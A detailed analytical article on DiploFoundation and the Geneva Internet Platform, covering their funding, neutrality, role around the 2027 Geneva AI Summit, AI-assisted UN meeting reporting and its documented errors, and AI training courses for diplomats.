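# DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform: AI governance and diplomacy

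## The foundation, the Geneva Internet Platform and their role in Geneva

DiploFoundation (Diplo) is a non-profit organisation that trains diplomats, especially those from small and developing states. The governments of Malta and Switzerland founded it in 2002, and it has offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington. It began by teaching diplomacy and the internet and now also covers artificial intelligence (AI). In Geneva, Diplo also operates the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), a Swiss government initiative that began in 2014. The GIP briefs diplomats on digital policy, hosts discussions and runs the Digital Watch observatory, a news and research website. People in the field call most of this work capacity development, meaning training and support that help officials and institutions take part in policymaking.

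### Small missions and scattered negotiations

States deal with international organisations through permanent missions, which are embassies to bodies such as the UN. A big country can post someone to its Geneva mission to work only on technology. In a small mission, the person who follows AI may also have to cover health, trade and human rights, and may have nobody in the capital to ask.

The digital part of that job alone is spread across many forums. In 2024 UN members were negotiating both a Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, and a convention on cybercrime. A UN working group in New York was discussing how states should behave in cyberspace, and an expert advisory body was drafting proposals on AI for the UN Secretary-General. Diplomats were already preparing the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN process that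 opened in Geneva in 2003. The OECD and the Council of Europe were also working on AI.

Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who led the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, expects AI to be governed through many different norms, with no single institution in charge. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) compared AI with the engine. After two hundred years, states govern engines through thousands of technical, legal and social norms. The rules for aircraft are much the same everywhere, while those for cars vary more from place to place. If he is right about AI, a small state will find it harder to decide which discussions to attend at any given time than to gain access to them.

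Geneva matters to internet and AI governance because many of the organisations involved are based there. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecoms standards, has its headquarters in the city. So do the World Trade Organization, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the two bodies that write most international industrial standards, ISO and IEC. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy, which debates but does not make binding decisions, has its secretariat there. Speakers at the GIP's launch said that half of all organisations working in fields related to internet governance were in Geneva (Astruc, *Geneva Internet Platform Launches*, 2014). They had an incentive to overstate the figure, but the concentration is real and has carried over to AI. Three international conferences on AI and the information society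 were scheduled in Geneva for early July 2026 alone, according to the Swiss government's *Federal Councillor Albert Rösti to open AI for Good Global Summit* (2026).

### From Malta to Geneva

Diplo grew out of a unit on information technology and diplomacy that Jovan Kurbalija started in 1992 at the Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies in Malta. In November 2002 the Maltese and Swiss governments set it up as an independent foundation. The UN's Economic and Social Council gave it special consultative status in 2006, which lets it attend UN meetings and submit statements. A year later the University of Malta accredited Diplo's online courses.

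Kurbalija has moved between the foundation and the UN for much of that time. He sat on the Working Group on Internet Governance, the expert group whose proposals led to the IGF, and in 2018 and 2019 he helped lead the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Diplo's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) names him as both executive director of the foundation and head of the GIP. He therefore runs both the independent foundation and the Swiss government's platform, which bears on the question of neutrality discussed below.

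The Swiss foreign ministry and the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) launched the GIP on 8 April 2014, after almost three years of discussion. Kurbalija said its tasks were to engage the people and organisations active in digital policy, foster digital governance, and monitor policy. By the launch, the platform had been working for some months. Twenty diplomats were halfway through its first "just-in-time" course, which prepared them for NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo later that month on the future of the internet. Diplo had noticed that diplomats often work on several negotiations at once in unrelated fields, so it built the curriculum around the processes they were following, Kurbalija told Astruc.

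The launch also included a demonstration of a text-mining tool that Diplo had run on all 188 written submissions to NETmundial. The tool counted keywords and classified the use of each as positive or negative. From the results, the team predicted which issues would divide the meeting and which concepts would shape its final text. Kurbalija said that the GIP would continue using such tools to observe negotiations. Nine years later, Diplo began using AI to write reports of meetings.

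### What the platform does

In 2024 the GIP held more than 60 briefings and consultations. They included public events, technical sessions on subjects such as AI safety and neurotechnology, and consultations with missions on cybersecurity and data governance.

The service closest to the original purpose is the Tech Attachés Circle, an informal group for Geneva diplomats who work on digital issues, with particular attention to those from small and developing states. Diplo lists eight meetings for 2024. On 8 February the group discussed the interim report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, the expert group that was then preparing recommendations on international AI governance. On 9 April it discussed the "zero draft" of the Global Digital Compact, the first full text for negotiators to work from. On 10 October, after UN members had adopted the Compact, it discussed the next steps and what the Compact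 meant for Geneva. Judging by these meetings, the service helps Geneva missions understand which parts of long documents, often ones being negotiated in New York, they will have to deal with.

The briefings have continued. Diplo's *Tech attache briefing* (2026) announced an invitation-only session for 19 March 2026 on who does what in Geneva's AI governance. The platform is twelve years old, and the continued need for such a session suggests that the list of institutions is growing quickly.

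Diplo publishes the dates and topics of the 2024 meetings, but not attendance figures or the names of the missions that attended. The figure of sixty briefings counts only what the platform offered. It is not known how many small missions used the briefings, or whether the briefings led any delegate to speak up in a negotiation.

The Geneva Digital Atlas maps the institutions in the city that deal with digital policy and profiles each one. It is also available as a pocket booklet, the Geneva Digital Passport. Every year the GIP gives the Geneva Engage Awards to organisations and permanent missions that communicate well online. Digital Watch's *The Geneva Engage Awards ceremony session* credits the Swiss authorities and the Canton of Geneva with supporting the eleventh edition, held in February 2026.

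The Digital Watch observatory published more than 3,000 updates on digital policy in 2024, about eight a day. It also published 48 weekly newsletters, and ten monthly ones in English and French. Separate pages cover long negotiations such as the Global Digital Compact and the WSIS review, so that a newly arrived diplomat can find the documents and see where the negotiations stand in one place. Part of the work now involves large language models, AI programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language. Diplo uses AI to translate, select material and report on meetings.

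Digital Watch's audience has grown quickly. Diplo reports 262,238 active users in 2022, 451,213 in 2023 and 798,000 in 2024. The last increase is 77%, but the annual report understates it as 57%. That percentage belongs to Diplo's main website, which grew from 403,218 users to 633,475 in the same year, and the report prints the same sentence under both sets of numbers. A more serious limit is that these statistics count all visitors equally, so a student who arrives from a search engine for half a minute counts as much as a delegate who consults the site daily. Digital Watch clearly has more readers than Geneva has diplomats, by a wide margin, but the statistics don't show how many of those readers are diplomats.

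### Who pays and who governs

Diplo is a small organisation, with an income of EUR 3,146,703 in 2024, up from EUR 2,864,734 in 2023. It spent EUR 2,708,902 on direct costs and EUR 298,218 on administration, which left a surplus of EUR 96,409 after finance costs. This income supported a team of 51 staff and associates, as well as lecturers and fellows, many of whom hold other jobs.

The published accounts give only totals, so outsiders can't tell from them what share comes from Switzerland. The annual report names the main supporters, and the Swiss state appears several times. The Swiss authorities support the GIP. The foreign ministry established the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace, a project on the responsibilities of companies and other non-state groups for cybersecurity. Diplo carries out the project with help from the canton, the telecoms company Swisscom and the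 bank UBS, among others. The Swiss development agency pays for work on digitalisation in poorer countries, and Diplo acknowledges that this support also strengthens Diplo as an institution.

Malta's money mostly helps people take Diplo's courses. Diplo reports that one Maltese fund, for small states, supported 62 participants from 16 countries in 2023, and that a second gave full or partial funding to 112 people from 43 developing countries. Malta also helps pay for the online classroom. The European Union co-finances a four-year project, begun in January 2024, to give civil society groups a stronger voice in internet governance, and Diplo coordinates it. The Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, supports related work. Governments and international organisations commission training, and some participants pay fees. Teaching remains a large part of Diplo's work. *From classrooms to workflows*,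 a Diplo publication, reports 640 participants in 26 online courses in 2025.

Project funding is temporary. In 2023 and 2024, the US mission in Geneva supported a programme called Policy Meets Tech, which taught diplomats from small and developing countries how cryptography, quantum computing and satellites work before covering the politics of these technologies. Diplo says participants rated it highly and wanted more. The programme ended in June 2024.

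Seven people sit on the board. The chairman, Bernardino Regazzoni, is a former Swiss ambassador. Victor Camilleri formerly represented Malta at the UN in New York and Geneva, and André Xuereb is Malta's ambassador for digital affairs. Maud Dlomo is South Africa's ambassador to Madagascar. Markus Kummer is a former board member of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, and Isabelle Ragonesi teaches international relations at the University of Malta. Kurbalija is the board's secretary. The members are diplomats and their close colleagues, which suits the foundation's clientele, and both founding states know some of them well.

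### How neutral is the platform?

At the GIP's launch in 2014, Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss ambassador to the UN in Geneva, promised that it would be first of all a neutral and impartial space for discussion. Diplo has called it neutral ever since. Diplo argues that governments, companies, academics and civil society need somewhere to discuss new digital issues outside formal negotiations, and that the GIP provides a place open to all of them.

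Diplo's work in 2024 is practical evidence of this. In the first half of the year it was running Policy Meets Tech with American support, and in July it hosted a summer school in Geneva for 22 students of the Beijing Institute of Technology. That year it also trained diplomats for academies in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates and coordinated a European Union project. Few organisations in the field can work with all of these partners. Switzerland also has an interest in the platform being impartial, since it would be of little use to a host country if Washington or Beijing thought it partisan.

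That interest is real, however, and Diplo does not hide it. The annual report presents the GIP as a "trusted and neutral space", and its next sentence mentions "contributing directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals in the digital sphere". Astruc noted that in 2014 the organisers already wanted the platform to affirm Geneva as the world centre for internet governance. The state has since spent heavily on the same ambition. In a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025), a senior Swiss official announced CHF 269 million to strengthen Geneva's role in multilateral cooperation.

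The two statements are consistent as long as neutrality means taking no side among delegations. They conflict when the subject is Geneva or Switzerland. States disagree about where AI governance should be based, and a platform that Switzerland supports in order to promote Geneva has a stake in that question. Digital Watch's February 2026 article *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, for example, praises the country's "high-trust political culture" and "lean but effective institutions", suggests that Switzerland could set a steady course for the next phase of AI, and contains no criticism of the Swiss plans. One article is weak evidence about a site that publishes thousands of items a year, most of them unrelated to Switzerland. Still, a reader who wants a critical account of Swiss AI policy would benefit from other sources as well.

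Within two days of the launch, a reader signing as R Tayob raised a different objection in a comment under Astruc's article. Tayob thought that Diplo had done great work but wanted the platform to take sides, in particular for the right to privacy. Tayob argued that rich countries had already beaten poor ones in the fight over who controls the internet's basic resources, and that neutrality after a defeat favours the winner. The worry is serious, though it comes from a single angry comment, and the GIP meets it only in part. The GIP does favour the weaker party by focusing on diplomats from small and developing states, but it offers them knowledge of the process, which does little about the imbalance of power that concerned Tayob.

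### The Geneva AI Summit

The Geneva AI Summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is the fifth in a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

In a press release of 25 June, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the Swiss Federal Council, the country's seven-member cabinet, said that it intended to host the summit. On 28 January 2026 it confirmed the plan and said that it had secured the funding (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). President Guy Parmelin made the plan official at the New Delhi summit in February, where he also named the United Arab Emirates as the host for 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026).

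In August, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gave the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate in charge of overall coordination. The environment, transport, energy and communications department leads the preparations, together with the foreign and economic ministries. The government puts the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million, roughly twice Diplo's annual income. In September the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, was confident of success on what Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026)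 called a rather small budget. Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss parliament, warned in the column *Parldigi direkt* on 25 November that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo.

Diplo's official role rests mainly on one sentence. The day after Parmelin's announcement, Schneider, a vice-director of OFCOM, told the New Delhi summit that Switzerland would help people find their way through the many AI forums, "in particular for less resourced communities", with its "long standing partners" Diplo and the GIP. This is public recognition from a senior official of the office that helped launch the GIP. Schneider also knows Diplo well, and the foundation's 2024 annual report lists him among its lecturers and fellows. He mentioned no mandate or budget for the task. In August, when the Federal Council set out who would organise the summit, it did not mention Diplo.

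The rest is Diplo's own initiative, which it acknowledges in the February article on Digital Watch by writing that it "is positioning itself as an active contributor". It set up a monitoring page, Digital Watch's *2027 Geneva AI Summit*, which gathers news, documents and events from the preparations. It also invited diplomats and experts to an informal lunch on the first Tuesday of each month, with a briefing on the summit preparations, AI governance and the latest technology.

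The Swiss government also has a programme of preparatory events, called the "Road to Geneva". OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes these as thematic meetings and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and organisers can announce them on the summit's website. Some carry a federal label. The Trust Valley Days, a digital security conference in Lausanne, received one in 2026, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Diplo's invitation to its "First AI Tuesday" lunches also uses the phrase "Road to Geneva 2027", but it dates from February, months before OFCOM described the official programme, and doesn't mention a federal label.

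## AI-assisted reporting on the UN and AI governance

The UN Security Council met for about 600 hours in 2023. The UN streams the public meetings live, but its official records are long PDF files that can take several weeks to appear, according to A Plus for Peace, a website on Switzerland's work in the Council. Listening to all 600 hours would take one person fifteen working weeks, far more than a small mission can spare.

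Diplo uses AI to write the first drafts of meeting reports. It called the system DiploGPT in 2023 and 2024 and now mostly uses the broader name DiploAI. By October 2024 the system had covered several hundred multilateral meetings, most of them on cybersecurity and technology.

### From a recording to a report

A speech-to-text model first transcribes the recording of a meeting. Software then searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the transcript. The language model uses this material to write, for example, a summary of a speech or an answer to a user's question. Engineers call this combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Because the model has a text to work from, it depends less on what it learned in training. The output can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong passages or the model misreads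 the text.

Diplo also fine-tunes its models, which means further training an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, such as diplomatic texts. Unlike retrieval, which only adds to the model's input, this changes the model itself.

Experts pick the background documents, draw up lists of topics, criticise the system's answers and write their own analysis. Diplo calls this combination of AI and human work "hybrid reporting".

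Diplo has publicly named most of these steps. Digital Watch Observatory's *The UN Security Council session on AI for peace and security* (2023) lists speech-to-text, retrieval, text generation, and fine-tuning with help from specialists in diplomacy and linguistics, but describes the models only as a mix of proprietary and open-source ones. Diplo has explained least about the final human check. It has described how experts helped shape the system, but said little about who reads a finished report before publication or whether that person compares it with the recording.

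### From raw output to the Security Council pilot

That 2023 page reported on the Security Council's first formal discussion of AI, which the United Kingdom hosted on 18 July. Diplo published the text as a demonstration and left it as the system had produced it, including the spelling mistakes. A notice warned readers that the text was not an official record and that Diplo could not guarantee its accuracy.

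Human experts had a bigger part two months later, at the General Assembly's general debate, the week in which national leaders address the UN. Diplo had reported on the debate every year since 2017. In September 2023 its experts and its AI system covered it together, publishing transcripts, an overall summary and a closer analysis of what leaders had said about technology. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023), 94 speakers raised digital subjects and 39 speeches mentioned AI, a sharp rise on 2022, yet digital matters made up only 2.51% of all the words spoken. That figure is useful context for people who spend the week at technology events, where AI can seem to dominate discussion across the UN.

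For the 2024 debate, Diplo added an AI assistant that answered questions about the speeches. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *UNGA79* (2024), Diplo's experts wrote daily updates and afterwards reviewed all the material to identify the main points on AI and digital policy. This account is more specific about what the humans did than Diplo's other accounts of hybrid reporting.

The Security Council pilot followed in October 2024. Switzerland, then an elected member of the Council, wanted to make its work more transparent and partnered with Diplo to produce AI reports on ten meetings held between January 2023 and October 2024. All ten were "signature events", the debates a country organises to mark its month in the Council's presidency, and touched on themes from *A New Agenda for Peace*, the UN Secretary-General's 2023 policy paper on conflict and security. The last two covered scientific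 developments (21 October) and women, peace and security (24 October).

The Council was a fairly new subject for the system, so Switzerland and Diplo trained it on the official transcripts of about twenty Council meetings and on the *New Agenda*. Security Council experts helped identify more than 400 topics in the paper, which became the system's classification scheme. They then commented on roughly ten versions of the question-and-answer module, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council*. "Trained" may be used loosely here, since twenty transcripts are not many for fine-tuning a language model and Diplo also mentions retrieval. Some of this material may simply have been added to the collection that the software searches.

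Each meeting had an automatic transcript, a report arranged by speaker, another arranged by theme, a set of questions and answers based on the *New Agenda*, and a knowledge graph, which is a diagram of the links between speakers, statements and topics. An overall report drew on all ten debates and included a chatbot. A diplomat preparing a speech on peacekeeping could ask the chatbot what other states had said about it, then look up the transcript.

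Diplo counted 185 speakers, 583 speeches and 396,172 words in the ten meetings. The total length was just under 56 hours. Diplo gave it as 201,221 minutes, but the figure is in seconds, as the breakdown into days and hours printed beside it confirms. Some topic counts are less informative than they look. Speakers mentioned "development" 1,665 times, but 919 of those mentions came from a single meeting, titled "Peace and common development".

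### Following the UN's AI processes

Much of Diplo's recent reporting covers new UN bodies and meetings on AI, several of which stem from the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, trace that forum to the Compact. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society use the Dialogue to discuss AI policy and compare experience. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

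The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the Dialogue with evidence in an annual report. According to the UN (2026), the panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The WSIS+20 review ended with a high-level meeting of the General Assembly in New York in December 2025. eTrade for all's *WSIS+20 highlights deep gaps in global digital access* reports that states at the meeting assessed what they had achieved and what was still out of reach.

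Diplo produces two different kinds of report on such events. At the General Assembly in September 2025, it published short daily "hybrid AI–human reports" of bullet points, each followed by the name of the state in brackets. The report on the second day appeared in Digital Watch Observatory's *LinkedIn expands AI training with default data use* (2025), a news round-up named after its unrelated first item. According to the report, Costa Rica wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons before 2026, and Sri Lanka had proposed a neutral AI zone.

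The format becomes ambiguous when several states share a bullet. One bullet credits Croatia and Cyprus jointly with four sentences, which range from the military uses of AI and robotics to the need for the UN to evolve. A delegate looking for allies on one of those points would have to go back to the speeches to find out whether both countries made it.

The other kind covers conferences session by session, giving each session a transcript, a summary and an analysis of the arguments. Digital Watch Observatory's *Just-in-time reporting with a human-AI edge* lists 50 session reports from the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos and four from the WSIS+20 meeting. It also lists two October 2025 meetings of the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, but those reports are password-protected. Diplo may be preparing some coverage for a restricted readership.

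Digital Watch Observatory covered the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026 in the same way, session by session. Its summit page, *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), lets visitors choose a "focus" from eight profiles, including diplomat, journalist, philosopher and contrarian.

*Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an eTrade for all page with the same introductory text as Digital Watch's own, lists eleven session reports from the first Global Dialogue, starting with the opening ceremony and ending with the closing plenary. They cover the Scientific Panel's presentation, the ministers' speeches and thematic discussions on subjects such as safety, human rights and unequal access to AI. Diplo also took part in the Dialogue. Kurbalija co-chaired the discussion on unequal access with a minister from Senegal and said there that AI was about knowledge more than data, so Diplo had a small stake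 in how that session was reported.

The Dialogue's co-chairs later published an official summary. CADE, the EU-backed civil society project that Diplo coordinates, announced it in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The Dialogue had drawn more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, and the co-chairs noted calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The official summary records where the co-chairs saw agreement, while session reports let a mission look up what a particular speaker said without waiting for the summary.

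### One statement, from transcript to summary

The coverage of one panel gives an idea of how much of a statement AI-assisted reporting preserves. Harvard's Belfer Center held the panel in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 to launch MOVE 37, a project on using AI in diplomatic negotiations. Digital Watch Observatory's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) contains a short summary, a long report and a transcript. Bracketed numbers link the sentences in the summary and report to the transcript, so readers can check them.

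One of the panellists, Gabriela Ramos, is a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. She described how 193 countries negotiated UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI during the pandemic. UNESCO received 55,000 public comments on the draft and, Ramos said, used AI to integrate them. She said more AI would also have been very useful for working out where each country stood.

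The short summary keeps both numbers but omits that UNESCO had used AI on the comments. It also wrongly presents the comments and the country positions as a single task for which Ramos wanted more AI. Anyone studying how international organisations use AI would miss an example from 2021. The long report correctly links her wish for more AI to mapping the positions, but it also omits what UNESCO did with the comments.

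Both versions also omit a part of Ramos's answer that a diplomat would probably have found important. Some countries that normally support international agreements did not want UNESCO involved in AI, and Ramos had noticed that this put the United Kingdom in the same position as Russia. She called the British and asked whether they were happy to be in that company. The call was clever negotiating, and it reveals something about British policy. The long report leaves it out but includes a slip of the tongue about keeping a "woman in the loop".

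The page also contains worse mistakes. The speaker list describes Ramos as a former co-chair of the UN's AI advisory body and as Spain's AI envoy for India. In the transcript, the moderator gives those titles to Carme Artigas, a colleague who could not travel to New Delhi. The long report also overstates the reservations of Charlie Posniak, a Belfer Center researcher, about language models. Posniak said that the models needed careful limits and that he saw them as central to a wider set of methods, including game theory. In its passage on disagreements, the report attributes to him a warning that the models' opacity makes them unsuitable for work on treaties.

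In the middle of Posniak's talk, the transcript repeats the same few words in a loop, a known fault of speech-to-text models. The summary still recovers the three technical problems that Posniak was listing. This is one session out of a great many, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But Diplo advertises "accurate transcripts", and an editor who had read the moderator's introductions would have caught the wrong job titles.

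### What the method is good for

Diplo publicly debated the limits of AI reporting before it published most of these reports. Höne (2023), in *Will AI take over diplomatic reporting (WebDebate #56 summary)*, recounts an online discussion with more than 200 participants. Liz Galvez, a former British diplomat who teaches for Diplo, distinguished factual reporting from analytical reporting. A factual report records who said what and when, for the ministry's files. Galvez had written such reports at the General Assembly and found the work tedious, since speeches are repetitive and rarely surprising. She thought AI could take over much of it. An analytical report explains what a statement means for the diplomat's own country and what should happen next. She could not imagine AI ever producing this kind of report, which draws on private conversations and trusted contacts.

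The word "ever" was risky even in early 2023, and language models have improved enormously since then. Her argument about sources holds up better. No model, however capable, can report a remark made in a corridor unless someone gives it that information. Diplo's system works from public recordings, which contain the positions that states want others to hear.

Umej Bhatia, then Singapore's ambassador in Geneva, warned in the same debate that AI-written text can sound authoritative without having any substance. He wanted diplomats to keep checking for mistranslations, double meanings and the implications of particular phrases. Kurbalija seems to agree. In a 2025 blog post, which Digital Watch Observatory's *UN reports at a crossroads* summarises, he accepted that AI was getting better at producing facts and summaries but thought people were still needed to read between the lines. He also wanted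 the UN to write fewer and sharper reports.

The New Delhi example suggests that even factual reporting is harder to automate than Galvez's distinction implies. The mistakes concerned plain facts, such as who held which job and what UNESCO did with its comments. Similar mistakes could do damage in a negotiation. For example, a summary might turn a state's request for limits on a technology into opposition to it. A delegation that was in the room would notice, but a small mission that relied on the report because it had nobody there would not. If summaries misstated the position in one of every hundred speeches, the pilot's 583 speeches would include about six governments or briefers whose positions were reported wrongly.

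The error rate is unknown. Neither the Swiss nor the Diplo account of the pilot includes an accuracy test, and there seems to be no published test of the later reports. Neither account gives the number of people who used the reports or the chatbot, and Digital Watch's overall audience figures don't separate readers of the AI reports from other readers.

Testing the pilot's summaries would not be difficult. The Security Council publishes an official record of its public meetings, so a researcher could compare a sample of the summaries with what the speakers said and count the omissions, distortions and wrong names. The researcher would need to exclude any meeting whose official transcript was among the twenty used in training.

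Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard (2025), in *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism*, set a stricter standard for AI tools that draw on diplomatic records. They want operators to keep prompts and outputs, maintain audit logs, submit to independent testing and report uncertainty clearly. They don't discuss Diplo, but its practice meets part of this standard. The bracketed numbers that link a summary to the transcript are a safeguard for readers who use them. The 2023 disclaimer was cruder because it applied equally to every sentence and didn't show readers which ones to doubt.

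Diplo also has a new competitor in the UN, which runs a public preview of a tool that automatically transcribes meetings shown on UN Web TV, including those of the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. The tool transcribes the original sound and each available channel of official interpretation, so it needs no machine translation. A second model tries to identify the speakers from clues such as the chair's introductions, and the system then labels the topics. Users can search the transcripts and jump to the matching moment in the recording.

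The UN warns that the transcripts are unofficial and that the software may get names wrong. In the machine transcript of the session that Kurbalija helped to chair, the UN's *Bridging AI divides* (2026), his surname appears within a few minutes as Courbalier, Kobalia and Cavaglia, so a search for his name would miss all three.

Even so, the tool provides the most basic part of Diplo's service, a quick, searchable transcript, directly from the organisation that holds the meetings. The UN also publishes the text in a form language models can easily read, so a mission with an ordinary AI subscription can summarise a debate and ask questions about it itself. Diplo still covers events outside the UN, such as Davos and the AI summits, and can offer background documents that specialists have selected. Its strongest advantage ought to be the people who check and interpret the output, but it has documented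 their work less than any other part of the process.

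## Teaching diplomats about AI

A diplomat who relies on AI-written reports needs some idea of how these systems go wrong. Diplo already had a course on AI policy in 2023. Since 2024 it has also asked some of its students to build an AI assistant.

### How Diplo teaches

Most of the courses are online, in groups of up to 30 with one or more lecturers. Each week the group reads a text in a virtual classroom. Participants and lecturers attach questions, objections and references to particular passages and reply to one another. There are also quizzes and group tasks, and the week ends with a live discussion on Zoom or in a typed chat. Diplomats do something similar in their ordinary work, when delegations go through drafts line by line and argue about them.

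Diplo's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) counts 20,041 of these annotations in 16 courses, or about 1,250 per course, and 8,405 replies. Participants are clearly doing more than downloading the reading. However, the count doesn't measure quality, because a sharp objection counts the same as a polite "I agree".

Diplo also runs simulated negotiations. In June 2024, 22 officials from ten West African countries and the commission of ECOWAS, their regional bloc, met in Accra to act out a session of the UN working group on cybersecurity, using chatbots and AI translation. A related workshop in Addis Ababa had led African Union diplomats to ask for more support in the real talks, so Diplo held an online briefing for African missions in New York and a session there during the working group's December meeting.

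Diplo now teaches AI through its AI Campus, a programme it launched in 2024. Kurbalija's *How to train diplomats for the AI era?* describes formats ranging from briefings of 60 to 90 minutes for senior people to a walk through Geneva's botanical garden, where plants serve as metaphors for AI. In another exercise, participants hold up strings of numbers that stand for a vector, the long list of numbers a language model uses to represent a piece of text. Digital Watch's *14th WTO Ministerial Meeting* shows the exercise done with the word "diplomacy".

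Diplo's regular courses are more conventional. Its *AI Technology, Policy and Governance online course*, scheduled for February 2026, starts with how neural networks and language models work, then covers jobs, development and human rights, followed by geopolitics and weapons. The last two modules cover governance. A shorter course, *AI in Diplomacy*, scheduled for June 2026, teaches prompting (writing effective instructions for a language model) and the use of AI in negotiation and reporting.

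### The AI Apprenticeship

The best-known part of the AI Campus is the AI Apprenticeship, an online course in which each participant builds an AI assistant. It first ran from October to December 2024, with 40 participants.

Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course* ran for eight weeks in autumn 2025. It began with an introductory week, followed by three two-week modules and a final week in which participants finished and submitted their projects. The first week of each module covered theory and ended with an online class. In the second week, participants worked on their assistants and could bring problems to an open session with the lecturers. The course took at least four to six hours a week, or roughly 32 to 48 hours in all.

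The first module covered prompts and data, and participants collected documents and set up a chatbot. The second explained how models learn and what weights are (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and participants tried fine-tuning. The third covered AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. By then, participants were revising their chatbots in response to user comments.

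Anita Lamprecht, a lawyer who took the course, wrote a series of blog posts about it. In *Part 3*, she explains how she planned two bots. One would preserve and extend what she knew about child safety in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that some technology companies are developing. The other would help her work through the International Telecommunication Union's many documents on virtual worlds. For each bot, she had to collect documents, write a system prompt (standing instructions that set its purpose and limits) and choose a language model. Diplo's platform let her change the model later without rebuilding the bot.

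Participants had to choose a subject they already knew so that they could check the answers. This is a good rule because someone who has seen a fluent but wrong answer about their own field has reason to be careful with fluent answers about other fields. Everyone in Lamprecht's class had a working chatbot within a month, though she gives no figures in these posts for how accurate hers were.

### Why build an assistant?

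Diplo argues that officials understand AI better once they have had to make it work. Speakers at a 2025 Diplo event for international organisations, summarised in Digital Watch's *Demystifying AI*, argued that theoretical sessions on AI ethics were not enough. Kurbalija said that anyone could set up a basic tool in minutes, but that fitting AI into an institution's work could take a year or more. He warned against consultants who sell AI as something that needs no attention once it is installed.

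At a one-day training event separate from the Apprenticeship, for example, Diplo's staff and the participants made the first version of a chatbot for the World Trade Organization's March 2026 ministerial conference. This took a few minutes of talking to an AI, but connecting the chatbot to Diplo's course materials and trade documents took hours. Diplo estimates that such a tool needs months to become really useful. An official who has been through these stages will probably ask a software seller better questions, especially about where the documents come from and who checks the answers.

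Diplo traces the method to Swiss vocational training, in which apprentices learn a trade by practising it under a mentor. Over two-thirds of Swiss students take this route after compulsory school, according to *Switzerland’s Apprenticeship Playbook for the AI Era*, a summary by the trade-promotion agency Switzerland Global Enterprise of a magazine article that praises Diplo's course. Both kinds of training include supervised practical tasks, but the comparison is loose because a Swiss apprenticeship usually takes three or four years, mostly in a workplace, while Diplo's takes about as many hours as one working week.

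Building a bot doesn't automatically make people good at spotting errors, either. In the fifth week, Lamprecht's class tried an OpenAI tool that shows how its models divide text into tokens, the numbered fragments they work with. The exclamation mark is number 0. In *Part 5*, Lamprecht asked Google's Gemini what the numbering revealed, and Gemini suggested that the model had learned from a lot of expressive language, possibly from the chat platform Discord. The actual reason is that the single characters follow the order of a standard computer character table, in which the exclamation mark is the first visible symbol.

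Lamprecht warned her readers that Gemini could make mistakes, and elsewhere in the post she writes well about how eloquent output misleads people, but she still treated Discord as a strong contender. She was outside her own field, so the rule about familiar subjects no longer protected her. Diplomats most want an AI's help with subjects that are new to them, and they are in the same position whenever they ask for it.

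### Who takes the courses and who pays

Diplo's annual report lists 30 certificate courses for 2024, counting repeats, up from 16 in 2023. Digital Watch's *Diplo Academy redefines diplomatic training with AI* gives 31 online courses for the same year, and neither source explains the difference. Digital Watch also reports that 92% of participants completed their courses and that 75% of learners came from developing and least developed countries.

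In 2025, the latest full year with figures, completion was again 92%, but the share from developing and least developed countries fell 11 points to 64%, according to Diplo. Digital Watch had described the 2024 share as a significant increase, so 2024 may have been an unusual year. Diplo should still explain the fall, since its main purpose is to help these countries.

Diplo ran the Apprenticeship three times in 2025, once specifically for international organisations in Geneva. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva*, from late February 2026, reports more than 100 participants over 18 months. If 40 of them were in the first group, the later groups had about 20 each. That group size suits a course with individual feedback, but the total is small for the diplomatic world as a whole. Diplo also trained another 225 people in 2025 through eight tailored activities, for groups including the Polish Diplomatic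 Academy and EU staff in Geneva who wanted to use AI in their daily work.

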